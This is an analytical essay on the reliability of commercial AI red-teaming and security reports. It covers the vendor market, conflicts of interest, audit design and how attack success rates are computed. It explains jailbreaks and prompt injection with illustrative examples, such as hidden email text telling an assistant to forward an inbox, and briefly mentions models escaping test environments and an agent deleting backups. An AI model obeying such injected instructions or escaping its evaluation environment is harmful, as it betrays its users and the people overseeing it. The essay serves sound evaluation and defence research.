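# How trustworthy is evidence from commercial AI security assessments and case studies

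## What AI security firms sell and what they publish

An AI security assessment looks for ways people could misuse an AI system or make it cause harm. An industry has grown up around these assessments since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Some companies attack AI systems for a fee, others sell software to protect them, and many do both. Businesses that run chatbots and AI agents (models that take actions through software tools as well as writing text) seldom describe their own failures, so much of what outsiders know about how these systems fail in use comes from what the security firms publish.

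In a typical publication, a security firm reports that its researchers broke a named AI product. How much readers can conclude from this depends on what the researchers did, what they compared the result with, and how many other products they tried.

### The basic terms

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. For example, a red teamer might try to talk an airline's chatbot into granting a refund that the airline's rules forbid. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy.

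A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system within an agreed scope, ending in a report to the client. A bank might give the testers two weeks and the address of its payment server, and put everything else off limits. *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance, lists this conventional testing separately from tests of whether the AI model itself can withstand attack.

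In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and finds an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by asking for bomb-making instructions as a scene in a novel. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the system reads. For example, someone sends a user an email containing hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the user's AI assistant follows them while summarising the day's mail. A guardrail is a filter, often itself a model, that vendors sell to block harmful inputs or outputs. One on a bank's chatbot might block any message that resembles a known jailbreak.

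A flaw is a weakness that someone could exploit or that could cause harm, whether or not it has. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm outside a test. For example, a tester who gets the email assistant to forward a dummy inbox has found a flaw. An incident occurs if a criminal uses that flaw against a paying customer.

### The suppliers

Automated testing tools send a model large numbers of attacks and record the replies. One such tool, Dreadnode's platform, runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, ranks the problems it finds by severity and matches them to published security standards, according to Otto (2026) in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*. Quality varies, and OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* helps buyers tell serious adversarial testing from "jailbreak-only"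 offerings. Its warning signs, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, include stock jailbreak libraries that a vendor passes off as original work, and promises of one-click testing or complete coverage.

Guardrail sellers screen a model's inputs and outputs after launch. Consultancies sell staff time, usually as one of many services in a general security practice. The UK government's 2025 *AI and software cyber security market analysis* counted 66 firms in the country offering security for AI systems, only 14 of which did nothing else. A year later, the government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* counted 111. A small group of evaluators, including Irregular, tests models for AI developers.

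Nobody has a good figure for what customers spend on red teaming. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that the market for securing AI would reach $4.8 billion in 2027. The breakdown in SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, gives $2.8 billion for 2026, which implies growth of about 69 per cent in a year. But nearly half of the money is listed under "other", and none of the named categories (application security, usage control, governance platforms and gateways) shows spending on testing separately.

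AI security companies raised 40 per cent of the $7.5 billion that went to cybersecurity firms in the first half of 2026, according to *Cybersecurity Market Review H1 2026* (2026) by Momentum Cyber, a firm that advises on security deals. That comes to about $3 billion, more than Gartner expects customers to spend in the whole year. The comparison is rough, since "AI security" can also cover companies that use AI to defend ordinary networks. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that HiddenLayer, an AI security specialist, raised that sum in September.

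Larger companies have been buying the specialists. *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, written in autumn 2025 by analysts at Forrester, another research firm, lists eight purchases in 18 months, totaling more than $2 billion. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes a widely used red-teaming toolkit. Two more deals followed in August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) and *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). In November CrowdStrike, a large security company, announced two acquisitions at once. Otto gives their prices, citing the Wall Street Journal.

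| Buyer | Firm | Announced | Price | What the buyer wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | 2024 | about $500 million (estimate) | Validation of AI models |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 2025 | $650 million | A security platform for AI |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | 2025 | $300–350 million | AI governance |
| Check Point | Lakera | 2025 | about $300 million | Guardrails for models and agents |
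| CrowdStrike | Pangea | 2025 | $260 million | Detection of attacks on AI |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | 2025 | about $250 million | Monitoring of AI use |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | 2025 | $180 million | Defences for running models |
| Tenable | Apex Security | 2025 | about $105 million | Risk management for AI |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | 2026 | undisclosed | Automated red teaming |
| Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | 2026 | – | Security and compliance |
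| Fortinet | Virtue AI | 2026 | – | Automated validation, runtime protection |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler | 2026 | $400 million | Monitoring of agents |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | 2026 | $95 million | Automated attack testing |

Promptfoo had just over 20 staff and had raised $23 million at the time of its deal with OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*, but OpenAI says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI will therefore own tools that some of those companies presumably use to test products built on its models. CrowdStrike will sell both testing for weaknesses and runtime protection against them. Both owners will have a commercial interest in what the tests find.

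### What reaches the public

A client's test report normally stays with the client, but vendors publish other material. They issue annual statistics, such as the number of attacks their product blocked or the share of surveyed companies that were attacked. They write case studies about how they solved a customer's problem, often without naming the customer. Their research teams describe individual flaws, often in products nobody hired them to test, and ideally include the steps needed to repeat the attack. Some firms rank the leading models by how well they resist a set of attacks.

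The reports that AI developers release with new models often describe what outside evaluators tried and found. More rarely, a security firm or developer describes its own failure, such as a model under test escaping its evaluation environment, the computers and networks meant to isolate it from real systems.

Most of these publications are also marketing. That alone does not make them wrong, and some of their claims are easy to check.

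### Existence, prevalence and effectiveness

Most claims in flaw write-ups are existence claims, meaning claims that a certain failure can happen. For example, a security firm might report that a bank's chatbot told one customer another customer's balance. One reproducible case proves that the chatbot can leak balances, and the firm's motives and the number of earlier failed attempts hardly matter. A commercial tester is as well placed to prove such claims as anyone.

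Models answer differently from run to run, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed. OWASP's buyer's guide treats reproducibility as essential for this reason, according to Help Net Security. An attack that works only once in thirty tries is still real, but the report should state the number of tries.

"One bank chatbot in five leaks balances" is a prevalence claim, or a claim about how common a failure or attack is. Annual statistics are prevalence claims almost by definition. Such a claim needs a denominator (the total number of tests, clients or events that the reported cases came from) and a fair sample. If the firm tested only banks that called because they suspected a leak, the figure may be accurate for those banks and useless for the rest.

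Vendor case studies usually make effectiveness claims, which say that a product or fix reduces failures. One example is "Our guardrail stops chatbots from leaking balances." Supporting this claim requires at least running the same attacks on the same chatbot with and without the guardrail. Otherwise, a low number of leaks may mean only that the model would have refused anyway. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in early 2025 that tests of guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the model. A story about one satisfied customer lacks this comparison unless someone measured failures before the product or fix was introduced.

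Evidence for one claim can mislead when it is used to support another. A successful attack on a chatbot shows that the chatbot can fail, but not how often its customers encounter the failure or whether the security firm's product would have prevented it. After a workshop with people from universities, government and companies, CSET wrote that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. A test that finds no weakness covers only one set of attacks, by one team, on one version of the system.

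### The charge of "security theater"

A 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Mellon University study, examined what people who claimed to do red teaming actually did. The researchers reviewed six exercises with public reports: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on its first two Claude models, and an open event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers, read comments that companies and others had sent to NIST, the US standards agency, and held a workshop with experts.

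The exercises had little in common. Some organisations ran a single round of tests, while others repeatedly retested the areas that looked worst. The attackers could be hand-picked experts, crowdworkers or other language models. Two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release, while crowdworkers got 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some crowdworkers kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untried.

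Reporting was as uneven. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises, and a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks, for only one. None had a complete account of its costs. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and the developers described their fixes in so little detail that Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether they had dealt with the risks. The exercises therefore support the claim above about existence but leave the one about effectiveness unresolved.

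Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with risks with disputed definitions, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with outputs that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private data.

"Security theater" refers to measures that reassure people without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues applied the term to the use of vaguely defined red teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern. They argued that without details of what testers found and what developers fixed, red teaming could become just a stamp of approval. They did not call the tests worthless, and in all six cases red teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

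Their evidence is limited here because five of the six exercises were a developer testing its own model, none was an ordinary engagement between a security vendor and a paying client, and the group could judge only what the organisers had disclosed. The group acknowledged that companies might be doing more internally than it could see.

### What red teamers have told interviewers since

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Serious findings at that stage mean expensive rework, and managers did not always want such findings.

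One tester recalled finding a way to pause the sensors that fed an AI weather-forecasting system. The weakness was in the system's architecture, and the defending team had no way to fix it. Leaders ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team [the defenders] to win," he told the interviewers. A second tester recalled a boss who hinted, on the fifth day of an exercise, that letting the defenders win would save trouble. These two were the only interviewees who worked for external testing firms, so the most direct testimony about testing for hire rests on two people's recollections. That is enough to show that such pressure occurs, but not how often.

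Other interviewees described tests with very narrow aims. An outside expert on a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. A chatbot could pass that test and still fail in ways that don't involve those terms. Ren and colleagues also found widespread distrust of automated tools. Of 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on the ones available. The tools may have improved since, but the distrust is relevant because many of the firms bought in 2026 automate testing.

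For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Several could not say with confidence when an attack had worked. The same prompt might succeed on one model and fail on another, or a reply might open with a refusal and then comply. A model might also answer a request for bomb-making instructions with harmless fiction. Evaluators have to decide how to count such cases before they can calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Even claiming that a failure exists requires agreement on what the failure was.

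Ten of the 22 reused other people's datasets and generally adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. One researcher found that a popular dataset with more than 100 harmful actions consisted largely of the same actions reworded. A vendor's stock jailbreak library could have the same defect, and a customer who sees only the number of attacks would not notice.

Nineteen of the 22 studied single-message attacks, although some knew that a model that refuses a blunt request may give in over a longer conversation. This fits a complaint from Majumdar and colleagues, whose lead author works at the AI company Vijil. They argue that red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan and has narrowed to looking for faults in individual models, with little attention to the software and people around them.

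It is hard to say how far any of this holds inside commercial firms, because few people there agree to be interviewed. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that industry red teaming often takes place in proprietary or confidential settings. They invited 16 industry practitioners and three agreed, compared with 19 of the 60 other people they invited. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students.

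## Who pays for the findings and how payment affects them

A company that sells guardrails earns more when AI systems look dangerous, so it has a reason to make failures look common and serious. A company paid to test a bank's chatbot has a reason to make the bank look good, because a satisfied client is more likely to hire it again.

The pressure to make threats look large mostly affects what firms give away, such as annual statistics, write-ups of flaws in other companies' products, and rankings of models. The pressure to keep clients happy affects the reports that clients commission, especially anything a client later shows to others, such as a letter telling customers that an outside firm has tested the product. A vendor's case study is under both pressures, because it has to start with a frightening problem and end with a satisfied customer.

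Many firms sell both testing and protection, so readers can't assume that everything a firm publishes is biased in the same direction. The same firm might exaggerate risks in its annual survey and understate them in a client's report.

### The sales cycle

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a prompt-injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he describes how a sale might go. The head of security at a large company keeps hearing about prompt injection and calls a vendor. The vendor runs an automated testing tool against the company's models and shows that they will produce bad output, from poor customer advice to hate speech. Alarmed, the head of security asks what to do. The vendor offers its own guardrail, which it claims will catch almost every attack, and the company signs a large contract.

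Schulhoff mainly objects that the test's result was almost inevitable. Every current language model is vulnerable to some attacks, so an automated tool that tries enough of them will always find failures. People with less financial interest agree on the underlying weakness. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper led from Carnegie Mellon University, notes that many of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI systems have no known fix.

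A buyer learns almost nothing about how their system compares with others from a test that nearly always comes back positive. Suppose the tool finds harmful outputs in 99 per cent of badly protected systems and 98 per cent of well-protected ones. A buyer who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that their system was badly protected should raise that estimate to only 50.3 per cent after a positive result. The failures are real, but they do not show that the buyer's system needs the product.

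It would be more useful to know what an attacker could do after a successful attack. Schulhoff argues that a jailbroken chatbot with no access to data or tools can do little harm, because the attacker could get the same text from any public model. This seems a bit too relaxed, since a chatbot can cost its owner money by promising a customer a refund, even without access to a database. An assistant that reads and sends email could do more harm, and he recommends testing the places where a model connects to other software. Schulhoff, who co-wrote a study of attacks on guardrails, also thinks they mostly don't work.

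He calls his account "somewhat speculative", and he describes no actual sale. His post ends with advertisements for his courses, a certification exam and private red-teaming engagements. He also recommends that companies retrain their security staff, and points readers to his own course for this.

Gray Swan, a testing firm, uses the same complaint to sell its own services. Its *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) accuses AI vendors of scaring customers and then producing the "antidote", but it later includes three paragraphs about Gray Swan's services, each labelled "Antidote". One of them says that more than 15,000 red-teamers have tried to break the latest models on the company's platform and "haven't failed yet". That claim supports Schulhoff's premise about testing, but it comes from a company that profits if the premise is true.

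Two insiders describe much the same sale, but both would gain if customers distrusted their rivals, and I wouldn't infer from their accounts how many sales go that way. A buyer can check their own case by asking the vendor, before the test, what result would lead it to recommend buying nothing.

### What payment did to pollution audits in Gujarat

The best measurement of what happens when a company pays its own inspector comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting factories there must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. A bad report can lead to a fine or closure. In 2009, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues began a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering all 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors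 and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement, in which each picks an auditor and pays the bill. For the other half the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced. These visits were called back-checks.
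- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also visited factories audited under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors, which showed how much the auditors had been hiding. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories were over the legal limit for particulates in the air, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of the factories as just under the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

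Some auditors probably never took the measurements. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 81 per cent less likely to report a violation as compliance, and false reports fell from about 29 per cent of readings to about 5 per cent. Several audit firms worked in both halves of the experiment at once, and the same firm reported more violations at factories that did not pay it, so the improvement was not only due to recruiting better auditors. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the dirtiest plants.

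Duflo and colleagues could not say which of the four changes caused the effect, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect, but that comparison was not randomised. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, back-checks would achieve little if a factory could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year.

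An AI tester is in a similar position to the Gujarat auditors, since the client chooses it, pays it and receives its report. The client's position can be quite different. The law required a Gujarat factory to buy an audit, and the report went to an agency that could shut the factory down. A company that hires red teamers voluntarily and keeps their report private may want to know what is wrong. The experiment is therefore a better guide to tests whose results reach somebody with power over the client, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, than to tests that only the client will see. Even in a private test, though, the person who commissioned it may not welcome bad news, like the boss in China who hinted to his testers that letting the defenders win would save trouble.

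The 29 per cent figure is not an estimate for AI. Two teams can measure the same chimney in the same way and compare the result with a legal limit. AI testing mostly lacks an agreed limit, and the developer may have updated the model by the time a second team arrives. These differences make false reporting harder to catch but also less necessary, since a tester can please a client without writing anything untrue. The tester can agree to attack only the customer-service bot and leave out the agent that can move money, or accept one week for a job that needs six.

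*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that when AI developers give outside evaluators access to confidential information, the two sides usually negotiate a private contract, and the developer can substantially affect the timing, the scope and whether the results are published. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and sometimes get only days.

### Which threats the security industry reports

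Cybersecurity firms were publishing free reports about hacking campaigns long before they had AI products to sell, and those reports show what happens when a firm's research is also its advertising. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examined 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres, to see how often they dealt with attacks on civil society. Civil society groups, such as activists, charities and journalists, face serious danger from government hackers but can rarely afford a security contract.

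They found that 82 of the 629 commercial reports, or 13 per cent, discussed such attacks. Only 22 made them the main subject, and 30 mentioned them in passing. Eight of the 629 tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although by 2018 Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, had detected the infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries.

These percentages don't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks is aimed at civil society. If the true share were 13 per cent, the firms' reporting would match it. Reports on a single hacking group are better evidence. Commercial firms published 57 reports on APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Fifteen mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Yet when the security firm SecureWorks counted the targets of an APT28 email campaign in 2016, activists, journalists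 and other civil-society figures made up 36 per cent, a share second only to the military's.

In another case, five commercial reports covered a group that had attacked Tibetan activists, and none mentioned civil society. One of the five, by the security company Trend Micro, listed a web address containing "tibetnews" in its technical evidence but did not discuss it.

Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the reports' role as advertising. Customers find it hard to tell which security firms are better, so a firm shows its skill by analyzing an impressive attack on an important victim. A researcher then at the security company Kaspersky described the purpose as a "PR-coup" that would attract subscribers and win the industry's respect. On this account, firms wrote about new techniques, well-known attackers and the sort of victim that might become a customer, without inventing threats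 or deliberately ignoring activists.

The study cannot show that commercial motives caused the gaps, as its three authors acknowledge. The independent reports have their own slant towards civil society. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, which supplied all three case studies, and the article ends with a call for foundations to fund more of this kind of work.

I think this study applies to AI more directly than the Gujarat experiment does, because the publications are of the same kind and some of the publishers are the same. CrowdStrike, which agreed to buy two AI security firms in November 2026, wrote some of the reports that Maschmeyer and colleagues collected. The sample ends four years before ChatGPT, so I am inferring that AI security publications probably include many reports of clever new attacks on famous products and few of dull failures, such as a small charity's chatbot that falls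 for an old trick, or an agent told to remove old files that deletes the backups with no attacker involved. Anyone who assumes that the most frequently published type of AI flaw is also the most common problem is making the mistake that the study warns about.

### The firms' side, and what reputation can do

Testing firms can reasonably reply that most clients pay them to find flaws. A tester who misses a flaw that a criminal later exploits may lose the client, so the hope of repeat business also encourages thoroughness. So does professional pride, since testers generally enjoy breaking into systems and want their peers to know when they succeed. Brundage and colleagues present conventional penetration testing as a model because testers attack a client's systems and still work with the client to repair them.

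Firms also get access that outsiders lack. Most independent evaluators see only what an ordinary user sees. A contractor under a confidentiality agreement can learn which databases an agent reads and what it is allowed to do with them. Gray Swan says it builds a replica of the client's whole environment for testing. A university group with no stake in the outcome would have less incentive to bias its findings, but it would often see much less of the system.

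Reputation is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it works only if somebody sees the report, later learns whether it was right and can take their business elsewhere. Public write-ups of flaws come close to meeting these conditions. If a firm publishes the steps of an attack and the attack doesn't work, other researchers will notice within days. A private report has one reader, the client, who will usually learn of a missed flaw only if somebody exploits it and the client's staff trace the damage back. Even then, the client has its own reasons to keep quiet, so the next company looking for a tester doesn't hear about it. A careful client can check the tester's work by planting a known flaw before the test or hiring a second team to repeat part of it.

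If the client wants a clean result to show to others, reputation gives the assessor more reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor in Gujarat gained from a "reputation for leniency", because that was what factories were looking for.

Publishing every report would help, but it would not fully solve the problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The financial auditors of Enron and Wirecard also published their opinions, yet both companies collapsed in accounting scandals.

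Evaluators of new AI models also depend on developers for access, even if they are non-profits that charge nothing. Developers grant access voluntarily and can refuse it next time. Brundage and colleagues think this may put evaluators under unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would lose them access to the next model. A company like Irregular, whose clients include the developers of the models it tests, depends on those developers for both fees and access.

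### Changing who pays and who chooses

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to argue that AI companies should not be allowed to judge the safety of their own systems. The non-profit think tank has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

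In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and dozens of co-authors propose that outside auditors use confidential information to check what leading AI developers claim about safety and security. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend weeks on one system and mostly take the company's word for what they cannot see. At the second, auditors spend months examining direct evidence and should be able to tell if a company has shown them only its favourable test results. The two highest levels would use continuous monitoring to catch deliberate deception, and are not yet practical. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second.

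The rules on independence become stricter at each level. At the first, auditors would disclose conflicts of interest. At the second, they would also have to draw revenue from several sources and observe a cooling-off period when moving between industry and auditing jobs. At the third, they could not depend on a single client for revenue or sell consulting to a client they audit. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop around for a friendly auditor.

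The proposal is surprisingly tentative about who should pay. It lists insurers, pools of money run by regulators, industry-wide levies and large business customers as possible payers, and singles out insurers and regulators because they would want an accurate picture of the risk. But it recommends none of them, on the grounds that there is too little evidence about which would work. This seems honest, but for now it leaves in place the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Several co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would presumably get more work if audits became normal.

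The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York only require such developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) calls the Illinois audit requirement the only one of its kind in US AI law, though the idea also appears in a draft bill in Congress.

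Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

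The developer still picks the auditor and pays the bill, however, which makes the law look more like the old Gujarat system than the reformed one:

| | Gujarat, usual rules | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, from 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
| What the fee depends on | Whatever the two sides agree | Flat rate, then accuracy | Anything but the result |
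| Repeat measurements by a second team | None | 20 per cent of readings | None required |
| What the state receives | The full report | The full report | A redacted report |

The ban on result-based fees removes the most direct way to buy a good report, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. Gujarat's usual rules also had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The Illinois audit rules set no limit on repeat audits by the same firm.

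Illinois does have one advantage over Gujarat, in that its audit reports are public. Each report must explain the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Journalists and researchers will probably read the reports closely, because they cover only a handful of very prominent developers. But both they and the state will see the reports with the developer's redactions. DLA Piper notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to see the full version, which the developer need only keep on file while it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

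The audit also covers only whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements, which include following the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. An auditor could confirm this without trying any jailbreaks. The law does not cover ordinary cases such as a bank hiring a security firm to test its chatbot. The bank will still choose the tester, set the scope and decide who sees the report.

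## How a red-team test is turned into a success rate

Whoever pays for a red-team test, outsiders usually see the result as a percentage, such as "attacks on the bank's assistant succeeded 30 per cent of the time". The tester makes several choices before calculating this figure, and each can change it a lot, even if everyone is honest.

The tester first chooses goals an attacker might have, such as learning another customer's balance or making an unauthorised transfer. The tester then writes attacks or has a program generate them, decides how many tries to make for each goal, and runs them. A judge decides which tries worked. The judge is often another language model, because people would need days to read 10,000 chatbot replies. Finally, the tester divides the number of successes by a total.

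Problems can begin with the requests a test uses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, re-examined a jailbreak study with 160 requests, each meant to break AI companies' usage rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The study had reported a success rate above 80 per cent for political requests on two OpenAI models. But the group found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten political requests. They judged seven to be borderline and two to be fine.

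### Attempts and goals

"Attack success rate" can mean two things:

- **Per attempt:** successful tries divided by all tries.
- **Per goal:** goals achieved at least once divided by all goals.

Suppose a tester pursues 50 goals against the bank's assistant, tries each one 20 times, and succeeds in 30 of the 1,000 tries. The success rate per attempt is 3 per cent. The rate per goal, meaning the share of goals achieved at least once, is 30 per cent if the successes cover 15 goals but 4 per cent if they cover only two. A vendor could truthfully publish either the per-attempt or the per-goal rate as the attack success rate.

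More tries raise the rate per goal even if the system stays equally strong. If each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in 100 tries and 99.3 per cent in 500. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore almost always get past a guardrail that stops 99 per cent of attempts.

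The formula works for one goal at a time, and putting an average into it can mislead. If half the goals have a 2 per cent chance per try and the other half are impossible, the average is 1 per cent, but 100 tries at each goal will achieve only about 43 per cent of the goals, and no number of tries will achieve more than half.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, saw something similar when it tried to make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, its staff report an average success rate of 57 per cent with one try and 80 per cent with 25. If every task had had a 57 per cent chance of success on each try, 25 independent tries would have raised the rate to almost 100 per cent, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

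The number of tries can also decide which of two attacks looks stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported 89 per cent success for a new jailbreak method on Meta's Llama 2, against 31 per cent for an older one. For each goal, the new method collected 392 replies and selected the most promising, while the older method got a single reply. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

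The Microsoft group then sent each of the 160 requests mentioned above to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88 per cent on that model, although that study used a different judge.

### Mistakes by the judge

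Now suppose that attacks on the bank's assistant really succeed 2 per cent of the time. The judge recognises 90 per cent of the successes but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the failures. For every 1,000 tries:

| | Flagged as success | Flagged as failure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real failures | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The tester reports 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate, and 49 of the 67 reported successes never happened. As a formula:

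reported rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

Such errors can also hide the benefit of a good product. If a guardrail halved the true rate to 1 per cent, the reported rate would fall only from 6.7 to 5.85 per cent. To correct the result, a tester can have people mark a sample of the replies, use their marks to estimate both error rates, and then apply the formula.

Comparing models is even harder, because a judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems against which attacks actually succeed half the time. The judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, yet it reports a success rate of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other, because its errors are mostly false alarms on the first and missed successes on the second. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook Claude 2.1's style of refusal for compliance,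 but rarely made that mistake with other models. Few jailbreak studies report the judge's error rates for each model.

### When every attack fails

A tester who makes 50 tries and gets no successes can report a success rate of 0 per cent. But if the true rate were 6 per cent, 50 independent tries would still all fail about one time in twenty (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05), so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 6 per cent. When every try fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 tries without a success.

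The tries also have to be independent. If 50 attacks are ten attacks reworded five times each, the bound could be closer to 26 per cent. The bound only applies to attacks like the ones in the test.

### Cisco's 100 per cent for DeepSeek R1

At the end of January 2025, while the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was in the news, Cisco announced that its researchers had attacked the model with a 100 per cent success rate. The team came from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco had bought the year before, and worked with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania.

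The testers drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection that Cisco says contains 400, and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each. The 100 per cent success rate is counted per request, so it means that the program found a jailbreak for all 50. Cisco does not state how many attempts the program made on each request. Fortune (2025) described the test as "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts", which makes R1 sound weaker than the test showed, since resisting 50 stock prompts is easier than resisting a program that keeps searching for new ones.

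The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their replies are, to zero. This makes a test easier to repeat. Temperature doesn't control how strictly models follow their guardrails, although ITPro took the zero setting to mean that they would follow them as strictly as possible. In the Microsoft group's experiments on Llama 2, the success rate for a single reply barely changed with temperature except at the highest settings.

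Cisco judged the replies with software that detects refusals, and people checked the results. But a model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test of a newer Chinese model, CAISI found that the best jailbreak for malicious hacking requests tended to make the replies less detailed. Cisco did not publish a measure of how useful R1's answers were.

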